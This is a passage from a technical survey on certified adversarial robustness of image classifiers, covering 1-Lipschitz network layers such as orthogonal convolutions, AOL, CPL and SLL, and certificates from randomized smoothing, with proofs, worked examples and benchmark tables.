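All the bounds so far apply to a trained network. From 2017 onwards, researchers also tried to build networks whose bound is small by design. If no layer has a Lipschitz constant above 1, neither does the whole network, and the ℓ2 certificate is the margin divided by √2. Computing this certificate takes only one run of the network.

Dividing a network's scores by its product bound gives it a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but it also shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the certified radius does not change. The radius grows only if the bound is close to the network's true slope and training produces large margins. The choice of layers determines how tight the bound is, and special loss functions help increase the margins.

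### Orthogonal weights

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a penalty to keep the layers' constants near 1. Brau and colleagues write the penalty for a weight matrix $W$ as

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2 ,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is zero when the columns of $W$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal. All its singular values equal 1, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing any length.

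Orthogonal layers avoid the loose bounds that misaligned layers cause. The earlier matrices with diagonals (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), for example, had a product bound of 100 but a true constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices stretch all directions equally, and their product is also orthogonal, so the product of their norms is exact. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions, but Luo and colleagues prove that its constant is still 1 if its rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

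The Parseval penalty competes with the classification loss, so training leaves the singular values near 1 but not exactly 1. If each of 50 layers has a norm of 1.01, the product is 1.64, and a certificate that assumes a constant of 1 is unsound.

Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides each matrix by its largest singular value. This takes little compute because the weights change little between training steps, so a single step of the power method, starting from the previous step's vector, is enough to update the estimate. However, normalization controls only the largest singular value. Normalizing the two diagonal matrices gives diagonal entries of (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1), and their product shrinks every input a hundredfold. The bound is now 1 and the true constant is 0.01, so the bound is still 100 times too large.

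### ReLU and the absolute value

Constraining the weights is not enough, because ReLU layers also shrink the gradient. For a two-class classifier, the best possible certificate is the input's distance to the decision boundary, and this distance has a gradient of length 1 at almost every point. Brau and colleagues note that the certificate is exact if the winning class's lead equals this distance.

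Suppose the classifier must accept the numbers between −1 and 1. The ideal lead is $1-|x|$, so the network has to compute an absolute value. With ReLUs this is easy:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

But the input weights (1, −1) and the output weights (1, 1) both have length √2, so the product bound is 2. Scaling both to length 1 gives $|x|/2$, and the lead becomes $(1-|x|)/2$. At $x=0$ the certified radius is 0.5, although the boundary is 1 away.

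Making a ReLU network larger does not solve this problem. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proved that a network is linear if its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, its activation is monotonic, 1-Lipschitz and applied to each neuron separately, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Backpropagation through such a network can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it, so every layer must preserve its length. A ReLU that is off sets its part of the gradient to zero. Every neuron that affects the output must therefore be on at almost every input, which makes the network linear. Anil and colleagues also found that when they tightened the Lipschitz constraint during training, ReLU networks kept most of their neurons on and lost much of their ability to compute nonlinear functions.

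Their remedy, GroupSort, divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so backpropagation through it preserves the gradient's length. The most common version, MaxMin, sorts pairs. Given $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, it returns $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$, which the output weights $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ combine into $|x|$. Both weight vectors now have length 1, so the bound is exact.

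Sorting a whole layer at once adds no expressive power, since a series of MaxMin layers can do the same by bubble sort. Anil and colleagues also found full sorting harder to train. They proved that if a norm-constrained network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each of its weight matrices with an orthogonal one, whose singular values are all 1, without changing the function the network computes.

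### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

Can such networks approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, or only some? Anil and colleagues answered this with a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximation. Take a set of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded domain, and suppose it meets two conditions:

- The maximum and the minimum of any two functions in the set also belong to the set.
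- For any two points and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some function in the set takes those values there.

The set then contains functions arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function. The proof starts with functions that each match the target at two points and combines them by taking maxima and minima. GroupSort networks meet the first condition because sorting computes both maxima and minima.

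Brau and colleagues point out that the theorem's proof for GroupSort networks uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over easily to ℓ2. One difficulty is that computing the maximum of two networks requires running both on copies of the same input. Copying a change to the input preserves its ℓ∞ norm but multiplies its ℓ2 norm by √2, which breaks the constraint. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of layers, as *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) observes. Unconstrained networks need only two layers to approximate any continuous function. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) shows that GroupSort networks can represent any piecewise linear Lipschitz function exactly, again with weight constraints that involve ℓ∞.

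For several years, these results suggested that ReLU was the wrong activation for 1-Lipschitz networks. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) even states that universal approximation requires an activation that preserves the gradient's length. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that ReLU works if the layers are residual, with the form

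$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \tau\,W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b), \qquad 0\le\tau\le \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}.$$

A small example shows how this gets around the earlier theorem. Take a layer with two inputs and a single ReLU, with $W = (-1, 1)/\sqrt2$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$. Its first output is $x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, which is the maximum of the two inputs, and its second is $x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, which is the minimum, so the layer is MaxMin. It leaves the input unchanged when the ReLU is off and reflects it when the ReLU is on. Both operations preserve the gradient's length, even though the ReLU by itself can shrink the gradient.

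Murari and colleagues proved two density results in ℓ2. The first result allows any width and depth and does not limit the norm of the first linear map. It requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in training. The second result places norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers and needs only a fixed width. Each constraint then applies to a single layer, so ordinary training methods can enforce it.

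Both theorems are about networks with one output, while a classifier has one score per class. Murari and colleagues write that their first result extends to several outputs, but Brau and colleagues, who cite the paper, describe the general case as unknown. A density theorem also does not guarantee that training will find the approximation.

### Orthogonal convolutions

For a fully connected layer, one can train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one before each use. But on a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels (values per pixel), a convolution's full matrix has 65,536 rows, and making it orthogonal directly would take far too long. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), by Prach, Brau and colleagues, gives formulas for seven layers that avoid this step. The computation these layers need depends on the number of channels $c$, the filter width $k$ and the image width $s$.

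**Björck iteration and BCOP.** The Björck iteration repeats the step

$$A \;\leftarrow\; A\big(I+\tfrac12(I-A^\top A)\big).$$

Each step changes a singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$, so a value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. If all the singular values start between 0 and 1, they approach 1 from below, so stopping early leaves the layer shrinking some directions slightly but keeps its Lipschitz constant at or below 1. A gradient step of the right size on the Parseval penalty is exactly one step of this iteration. Anil and colleagues used two or three steps during training and at least 15 at the end.

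BCOP, from 2019, orthogonalizes $2k-1$ small matrices by Björck iteration and combines them into an orthogonal $k \times k$ convolution, so a 3 × 3 filter needs five matrices. With $c$ channels, this takes on the order of $c^3k^3$ multiplications, plus $c^3k$ for each Björck step. The result is an ordinary filter, so the trained network runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

**The Cayley transform.** Trockman and Kolter's layer from 2021 subtracts a matrix's transpose from it to get a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, meaning that $A^\top=-A$, and computes

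$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

Take free parameters with rows (2, 0.7) and (0.2, −1). Subtracting the transpose gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\-0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I+A)^{-1}=\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and therefore

$$Q=\frac{1}{1.25}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

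Both columns have length $\sqrt{0.36+0.64}=1$, and their inner product is $-0.48+0.48=0$, so $Q$ is orthogonal. It rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as the reflection with diagonal (1, −1).

Trockman and Kolter applied this to convolutions using the Fourier transform. If the image wraps around at its edges, the transform turns the convolution into a separate $c\times c$ matrix for each frequency, and the convolution is orthogonal if all of these matrices are. There are about $s^2$ frequencies, so the computation grows as $s^2c^3$. LOT, from 2022, also works frequency by frequency but uses $V(V^\top V)^{-1/2}$, which it computes with ten steps of Newton's method.

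**Skew-orthogonal convolutions (SOC).** The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix,

$$\exp(A)=I+A+\frac{A^2}{2!}+\frac{A^3}{3!}+\cdots,$$

is also orthogonal, because its transpose is $\exp(-A)$, which is its inverse. Singla and Feizi (2021) replaced the powers of $A$ with repeated convolutions. They kept five terms of the series during training and twelve afterwards. Preparing the weights takes little work, but every input has to pass through several convolutions per layer, even in the finished network.

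### AOL, CPL and SLL

Three other layers guarantee a constant of at most 1 without requiring exact orthogonality. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, multiply a free matrix $P$ by a diagonal matrix $D$ with

$$D_{ii}=\Big(\sum_j |P^\top P|_{ij}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

Write $y=Dx$. Since $|y_iy_j|$ is at most $(y_i^2+y_j^2)/2$ and $P^\top P$ is symmetric,

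$$\|PDx\|^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i,j}|P^\top P|_{ij}\,\frac{y_i^2+y_j^2}{2} \;=\; \sum_i y_i^2\sum_j|P^\top P|_{ij} \;=\; \|x\|^2 ,$$

so the layer never lengthens a vector. When the columns of $P$ are at right angles, the scaling simply gives each one length 1. It turns both of the earlier diagonal matrices into the identity, whereas spectral normalization left a hundredfold gap. For columns that are not at right angles, it shrinks some directions. With rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), for instance, the singular values after scaling are 1 and 0.41. For a convolution, computing $D$ takes on the order of $c^3k^4$ multiplications, and the finished network has no extra work to do.

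*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the convex potential layer (CPL), which is the residual layer above with the largest permitted step, $\tau=2/\|W\|^2$. Its branch moves the input down the slope of a convex function. This never moves two points farther apart, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whereas the bound for an ordinary residual layer is 1 plus the constant of its branch.

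The proof uses the same inequality as LipSDP. Let the layer's input change by $\Delta x$, the inputs to the ReLUs by $\Delta u=W\Delta x$ and their outputs by $\Delta v$. The squared length of the change in the layer's output is

$$\|\Delta x\|^2-\frac{4}{\|W\|^2}\langle\Delta u,\Delta v\rangle+\frac{4}{\|W\|^4}\|W^\top\Delta v\|^2 .$$

The last term is at most $4\|\Delta v\|^2/\|W\|^2$. For each ReLU, $\Delta v(\Delta u-\Delta v)\ge0$, so $\langle\Delta u,\Delta v\rangle$ is at least $\|\Delta v\|^2$. The sum of the last two terms is therefore at most zero. CPL needs two convolutions per input and estimates $\|W\|$ with the power method.

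CPL scales all its neurons by the same factor. SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), gives neuron $i$ its own factor, $2/\sum_j|WW^\top|_{ij}$, taken from the AOL formula. LipSDP-Neuron refines LipSDP-Layer in the same way. The 2023 paper derives spectral normalization, orthogonal layers, AOL and CPL from one algebraic condition. SLL also has a trainable weight for each neuron, but Prach, Brau and colleagues found that this adds no flexibility because the other parameters can absorb it.

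*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cites experimental evidence that AOL, CPL and SLL layers are often close to orthogonal by the end of training, even though they aren't required to be.

### The 2024 comparison

The papers that introduced these layers used different architectures and training times, so their results are hard to compare. Prach and colleagues put all seven layers into the same convolutional network with MaxMin activations and trained each version for 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They fixed the training time because 1-Lipschitz networks learn too slowly to reach their final accuracy in practice. They tried four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting.

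The table gives the best certified robust accuracy over the network sizes tested, in percent, at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 ≈ 0.14. The second column shows how many times the network with about 25 million parameters could go through the CIFAR training images in two hours. Tiny ImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes, and Imagenette has larger ones in ten easily distinguished classes.

| Layer | Passes in 2 hours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
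|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP | 94 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SOC | 201 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| AOL | 367 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| CPL | 522 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |

Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, since it trains almost as fast as an ordinary convolution and ranks near the top on most datasets. They suggest SOC when computing power is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP when the finished network must run fast. Cayley and LOT layers store a matrix for each frequency, so their memory use grows with the area of the image. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory.

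Exact orthogonality gave no consistent advantage. CPL, which is not orthogonal, beat the orthogonal layers BCOP and Cayley on every dataset. Prach and colleagues expected that layers that only limit the Lipschitz constant might suffer from vanishing gradients, but found no sign of it. They attribute the differences mainly to how easily a layer can leave its input unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC contain something like a skip connection, AOL and LOT start training close to the identity, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. They suggest that combining MaxMin with layers far from the identity makes the outputs for different images more alike, which reduces the margins. The table supports this explanation only in part, since SLL has a skip connection but tied with Cayley for last place on CIFAR-100.

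The largest networks were usually not the best, though they also completed the fewest training passes in 24 hours. Fitting the training images seems to be the main obstacle, as *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) also observes. That paper proposes replacing the MaxMin activation with one shaped like the letter N.

The distance of 36/255 is also very small for large images. On a 256 × 256 colour photograph, it allows an attacker to change 1,296 of the 196,608 colour values by one brightness step each. The Imagenette figures are therefore weak evidence of robustness to larger changes.

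Some layers had problems not visible in the accuracy figures. According to the appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), long CPL training runs sometimes failed with numerical errors, and one small CIFAR-100 network had 1% accuracy, no better than guessing. The appendix also explains why the comparison leaves out two other layers. With the published code for ECO, an orthogonal convolution, the variation among a batch of images grew from layer to layer, which is impossible in a 1-Lipschitz network. In a network of Sandwich layers, the gradient shrank from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first, so the early layers could hardly learn.

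The problem with Sandwich layers may depend on the architecture. *LipKernel* (2024) introduces another convolutional layer and tests it on small networks, where Sandwich layers were slightly more accurate and robust than LipKernel layers. LipKernel layers were more accurate than AOL and orthogonal layers, and much more robust when the whole network's Lipschitz constant was at most 1 or 2.

Other methods produce orthogonal matrices with less computation. One from 2024 uses the Cholesky decomposition instead of LOT's matrix square root, and BRONet (2025) builds its layers from reflections. LipNeXt updates its weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices during training, so it has no unconstrained matrix to convert. Brau and colleagues know of no way to do this for convolution filters, and LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts of parts of the image.

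### Networks for ℓ∞ changes

Orthogonal layers preserve ℓ2 length but can increase ℓ∞ size. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn (1, 1) into (√2, 0). The only matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ size of every vector are those that reorder its coordinates and flip their signs, and training cannot adjust such matrices gradually. Anil and colleagues therefore required only that the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1, and used GroupSort as the activation.

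This constraint severely limits networks with ordinary activations. Suppose a neuron has to compute the maximum of $d$ inputs. Its absolute weights add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than $1/d$. Raising that input from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0 raises the maximum by 1, but changes the neuron's output by at most $1/d$. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that a standard Lipschitz network of any size, with any Lipschitz activation, still has an error on the order of $1-1/d$ when approximating the maximum.

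In 2021 Bohang Zhang, Tianle Cai and colleagues proposed a different kind of neuron, which computes a distance instead of a weighted sum:

$$\|x-w\|_\infty + b .$$

By the triangle inequality, changing every coordinate of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ changes this output by at most $\varepsilon$. The neuron, and any network made of such neurons, is thus 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ for any $w$ and $b$. One neuron can also compute the maximum of its inputs exactly. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, setting every coordinate of $w$ to −1 gives a distance of 1 plus the largest input, and $b=-1$ removes the extra 1.

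The earlier formula gives such a network a certified ℓ∞ radius of half its margin. Anil and colleagues print a condition for their own ℓ∞ networks that would allow a radius four times as large, which cannot be right. If the two scores are $x$ and $-x$, the margin at $x=0.5$ is 1, so their condition would certify any radius below 2, but a change of 0.5 already produces a tie.

Distance neurons are harder to train than ordinary ones. Each neuron's output depends only on the coordinate where $x$ and $w$ differ most, so at each step the gradient reaches only one of its weights.

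## From 2019: Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gets smoothness from averaging, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network gets it from its layers, so randomized smoothing works with any classifier and needs no access to its internals. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the given classifier (the base classifier) on each copy, and outputs the most common label. The certificate applies to the resulting classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the base classifier, which may be as fragile as before.

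The first proof came from research on privacy. A computation is differentially private if changing one person's record barely changes the probabilities of its outputs, and adding noise is the usual way to achieve this. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a small change to an image like a changed record, which limits how far the vote can shift. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) credit them with the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet and prove a much larger radius for the same construction.

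### The certified radius

Let the noise be Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Write $p_A$ for the probability that the base classifier gives the most common label $A$ to a noisy copy of $x$, and $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up. Let $\Phi(a)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.33$. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues states that the smoothed classifier keeps the label $A$ for every change of ℓ2 length below

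$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With only two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, that gives $0.5\times2.33\approx1.16$. The privacy-based formula gives 0.28 for the same values, about a quarter as much. After the privacy-based paper but before Cohen and colleagues' paper, Li and colleagues used information theory to prove a radius only moderately smaller than Cohen and colleagues' radius.

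The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may have any architecture and even jumps.

### A proof from a Lipschitz property

Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on statistical tests. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof, which shows that smoothing is a Lipschitz method like the others.

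Take a function $f$ with values between 0 and 1, for example one that equals 1 wherever the base classifier answers $A$ and 0 elsewhere. Its smoothed version $\hat f(x)$ is the average of $f(x+\varepsilon)$ over the noise $\varepsilon$. One can write this average as an integral of $f$ against a bell curve centred at $x$. Since $x$ appears only in the bell curve, $\hat f$ has a gradient everywhere, even if $f$ jumps. In a direction $u$ of length 1, the slope is

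$$\langle u,\nabla\hat f(x)\rangle=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[Z\,f(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad Z=\frac{\langle u,\varepsilon\rangle}{\sigma},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable.

How steep can this be if the average of $f$ is $p$? The steepest choice puts $f=1$ where $Z$ is largest and $f=0$ everywhere else. To make the average come out at $p$, the cut must be at $Z=-a$ with $a=\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Writing $\varphi$ for the standard bell curve, the expectation is then

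$$\int_{-a}^{\infty}s\,\varphi(s)\,ds=\varphi(a),$$

so the slope of $\hat f$ is at most $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$. That is $0.40/\sigma$ for an evenly split vote but only $0.027/\sigma$ at $p=0.99$. A nearly unanimous vote can change only slowly.

The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, so applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the smoothed score cancels the factor $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$ in the bound. The function $\Phi^{-1}(\hat f(x))$ is therefore $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz for any $f$.

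The certificate follows as it did for ordinary scores. A change $\delta$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raises $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most as much, so the two cannot become equal until $2\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ reaches their original difference. Solving for $\|\delta\|_2$ gives $R$.

Without the transformation, one would have to use the steepest slope, $0.40/\sigma$, for every vote. In the example above, the radius would drop from 1.16 to 0.61, and no vote could give a radius above $1.25\sigma$. Salman and colleagues also prove a plain bound, but their constant is $0.80/\sigma$, twice what is necessary, because their proof doesn't use the fact that $f$ is never negative. They remark that the plain and transformed bounds agree when $p_A$ and $p_B$ are close, which is true only if the constant is $0.40/\sigma$.

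### In what sense the radius is tight

The steepest $f$ in the proof is a linear classifier whose decision boundary is perpendicular to the change. Cohen and colleagues use it to show that nobody can improve the formula without more information. For any change longer than $R$, some base classifier has exactly the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ at $x$, but its smoothed version no longer predicts $A$ after that change.

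If the base classifier is linear with two classes, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. Smoothing doesn't change such a classifier's decisions, because a Gaussian centred on one side of the boundary has more than half its mass on that side. In the first section's example, the weight difference is (3, 4) and the margin is 2, so the boundary is 0.4 away. With $\sigma=0.5$, the winning class gets $\Phi(0.4/0.5)\approx0.788$ of the vote, and the formula gives a radius of $0.5\times0.8=0.4$.

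For a particular nonlinear classifier, the certified radius can underestimate the true one by any amount. Cohen and colleagues construct an example on the number line with $\sigma=1$, in which the base classifier answers "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" everywhere else. At $x=0$, about 54% of noisy copies get "yes", which certifies a radius of 0.1. But noisy copies are most likely to land in the "no" interval when $x$ is at its centre, so "yes" wins by more at every other point, and no change of any size flips the smoothed label. The formula still gives 0.1 because it uses only the vote at $x$, and a linear classifier could have produced the same vote.

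### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in two steps. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as a guess at $A$. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies, count how many receive that label, and compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$ that is correct with probability at least 0.999. The second batch has to be new because a label's count in the batch used to select it tends to overstate its probability. If $\underline{p_A}$ exceeds 1/2, the procedure returns the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise it abstains.

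If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the confidence bound on $p_A$ is about 0.989, and for $\sigma=0.5$ the radius falls from 1.163 to 1.145. If 990 out of 1,000 agree, which is the same proportion, the radius falls to about 0.99.

The certifier can issue a false certificate, but the chance is at most 0.001 for each input, so a test on 500 images produces at most 0.5 false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for these errors and found that it made almost no difference to their certified accuracy.

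A larger problem is the ceiling on the radius. Even if all $n$ copies receive the same label, the best lower bound on $p_A$ with failure probability $\alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the radius cannot exceed $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. For $n=100{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the bound on $p_A$ is 0.99993 and the ceiling is about $3.8\sigma$. The number of samples needed grows rapidly as the ceiling rises.

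| Certified radius | Unanimous votes needed (failure probability 0.001) |
|---|---|
| 2σ | about 300 |
| 3σ | about 5,100 |
| 3.8σ | 100,000 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 samples. At that speed, certifying a radius of $5\sigma$ would take more than seven hours per photograph.

Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the leading label was not far enough ahead. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can cause abstentions even with a change within the certified radius. Such a change cannot make another label win the exact vote, but it can bring that vote so close to a tie that a finite sample is not enough to determine the winner.

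The procedure also abstains more often than it needs to when there are many classes, because it replaces the runner-up's probability with $1-p_A$, which assumes that all the other votes go to a single class. Suppose the top label gets 45% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%. With $\sigma=0.5$ the theorem gives a radius of 0.29, but the procedure abstains because 45% is below half.

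Using the runner-up's own probability requires bounds that hold for every class at once. The standard method divides the permitted failure probability by the number of classes, which leaves one in a million for each ImageNet class and widens every interval. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) reduces this widening by using the first small batch to merge rare classes into one group. The group's total share is an upper bound on the share of each class in it, so one interval covers them all and the failure probability typically has to be split only three to five ways. On ImageNet, this did about as well as the better of the two older methods at both small and large radii. The paper also gives a counterexample to earlier procedures that split the failure probability only two ways without merging classes. Certificates from those procedures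 could therefore fail more often than claimed.

### Results on ImageNet

The base classifier has to recognize images under heavy noise. At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to a 224 × 224 colour photograph has a length of about 194, a hundred times the largest radius the method can certify at that noise level. Ordinary networks are not trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 on images with the same amount of noise.

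Salman and colleagues improved the training by attacking the smoothed classifier and training on noisy copies of the altered images. Their attack looks for a change that minimizes the correct class's average probability over the noisy copies. Earlier attacks tried to raise the average loss instead, which is the wrong target. Suppose one change gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 on two noisy copies, and another gives it 0.3 on both. The first change produces the higher average loss, because the logarithm makes the loss at 0.0001 very large, but the second produces the lower average probability, 0.3 rather than 0.45. Training against ordinary attacks on the base classifier gave noticeably smaller certificates.

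The table gives certified robust accuracy on ImageNet for the best model at each radius. The second and third columns describe the models of Cohen and colleagues.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 57% | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 19% | 28% |
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |

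A change of length 0.5 can alter 1,000 colour values by about four brightness steps each. More noise raises the ceiling on the radius but destroys detail, so accuracy on unaltered images falls from 67% to 44% as $\sigma$ goes from 0.25 to 1. (A summary table in the 2019 paper attributes the 19% at radius 2 to $\sigma=0.5$. That cannot be right, since the ceiling at this noise level is 1.9, and the detailed results give $\sigma=1$.)

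Cohen and colleagues reported that no other certified method at the time worked on ImageNet at full resolution. On CIFAR-10, they compared smoothing with the strongest earlier method, from Wong and colleagues, which trains a network so that a relaxation-based verifier can certify it. With the same small network as its base, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. They attributed this to the other method's training, which regularized the network so heavily that many of its weights became zero. Unlike smoothing's guarantees, however, those of Wong and colleagues hold with certainty.

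The theorem accepts any base classifier, including an ordinary network with a denoiser in front of it. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined a pre-trained classifier with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Without training either network for the purpose, they certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. The denoiser has to run on every noisy copy, which adds computation to each certificate.

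According to Brau and colleagues, the main drawbacks of smoothing include the amount of computation it needs, which rises with the confidence demanded, and a guarantee that is only probabilistic. The next section compares smoothing's accuracy on ImageNet with that of 1-Lipschitz networks, which need only a single run.

### ℓ∞ radii and dimension

Dividing any certified ℓ2 radius $R$ by $\sqrt d$ gives a certified ℓ∞ radius. In 2019 this worked well for small images. On CIFAR-10, where $\sqrt d\approx55$, Salman and colleagues used it to certify 68.2% of images against changes of up to two brightness steps in every colour value, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet, where $\sqrt d\approx388$, they reported 38.2% for one step, although they checked an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, slightly below the 1.52 that one step requires.

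For Gaussian noise, the tightness theorem rules out a cleverer proof that avoids the division by $\sqrt d$. A change that moves every coordinate by slightly more than $R/\sqrt d$ has an ℓ2 length above $R$, so it flips the smoothed label for some base classifier with the same vote.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give natural guarantees for other norms, but results from 2020 were discouraging for ℓ∞. Kumar, Levine and colleagues studied a broad class of noise distributions whose coordinates are independent and identically distributed. They proved that for $p>2$ the largest ℓp radius such noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$. For ℓ∞ this is $1/\sqrt d$, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. Blum and colleagues showed that if a noise distribution certifies a fixed ℓ∞ radius for all base classifiers, its variance in almost every pixel must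 grow in proportion to $d$.

For example, changing every colour value in an ImageNet photograph by eight brightness steps gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 12.2. With a ceiling of $3.8\sigma$, Gaussian smoothing cannot certify this change unless $\sigma$ is at least 3.2, which is more than three times the whole range from black to white.

Larger images tolerate more noise, which offsets part of the effect. Cohen and colleagues show this by doubling an image's width and height and having the base classifier first average each block of four pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the larger image can tolerate twice the noise with the same vote, and its ℓ2 radius doubles. But $\sqrt d$ also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

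### Using the base classifier's own Lipschitz constant

These limits apply to certificates that use only the votes. They come from the worst case, a base classifier whose score jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. Such a jump is impossible if the scores are known to change gradually, and Delattre and colleagues work out the radius for this case.

Suppose the base classifier returns a probability for each class, and that each probability is $L$-Lipschitz. Smoothing now averages these probabilities instead of counting labels. The steepest function allowed is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of $1/L$. Its slope is $L$ on the ramp and zero elsewhere, so the slope of its smoothed version is $L$ times the probability that the noise lands on the ramp. For a given average $p$, the slope of $\Phi^{-1}(\hat f)$ is therefore at most

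$$\frac{L\cdot\Pr(\text{noise lands on the ramp})}{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}.$$

As $L$ grows, the ramp narrows to a jump and the expression tends to the usual $1/\sigma$.

With $L=4$ and $\sigma=0.12$, values that Delattre and colleagues use for illustration, the usual limit is 8.3. The new limit is about 7.0 when the average is one half and 7.5 when it is 0.99, so the certified radius is about 10% to 20% larger. With $\sigma=0.5$ and an average of one half, the gain is only about 1%, because the noise is so wide that it hardly matters whether the classifier's output changes abruptly or gradually at the boundary.

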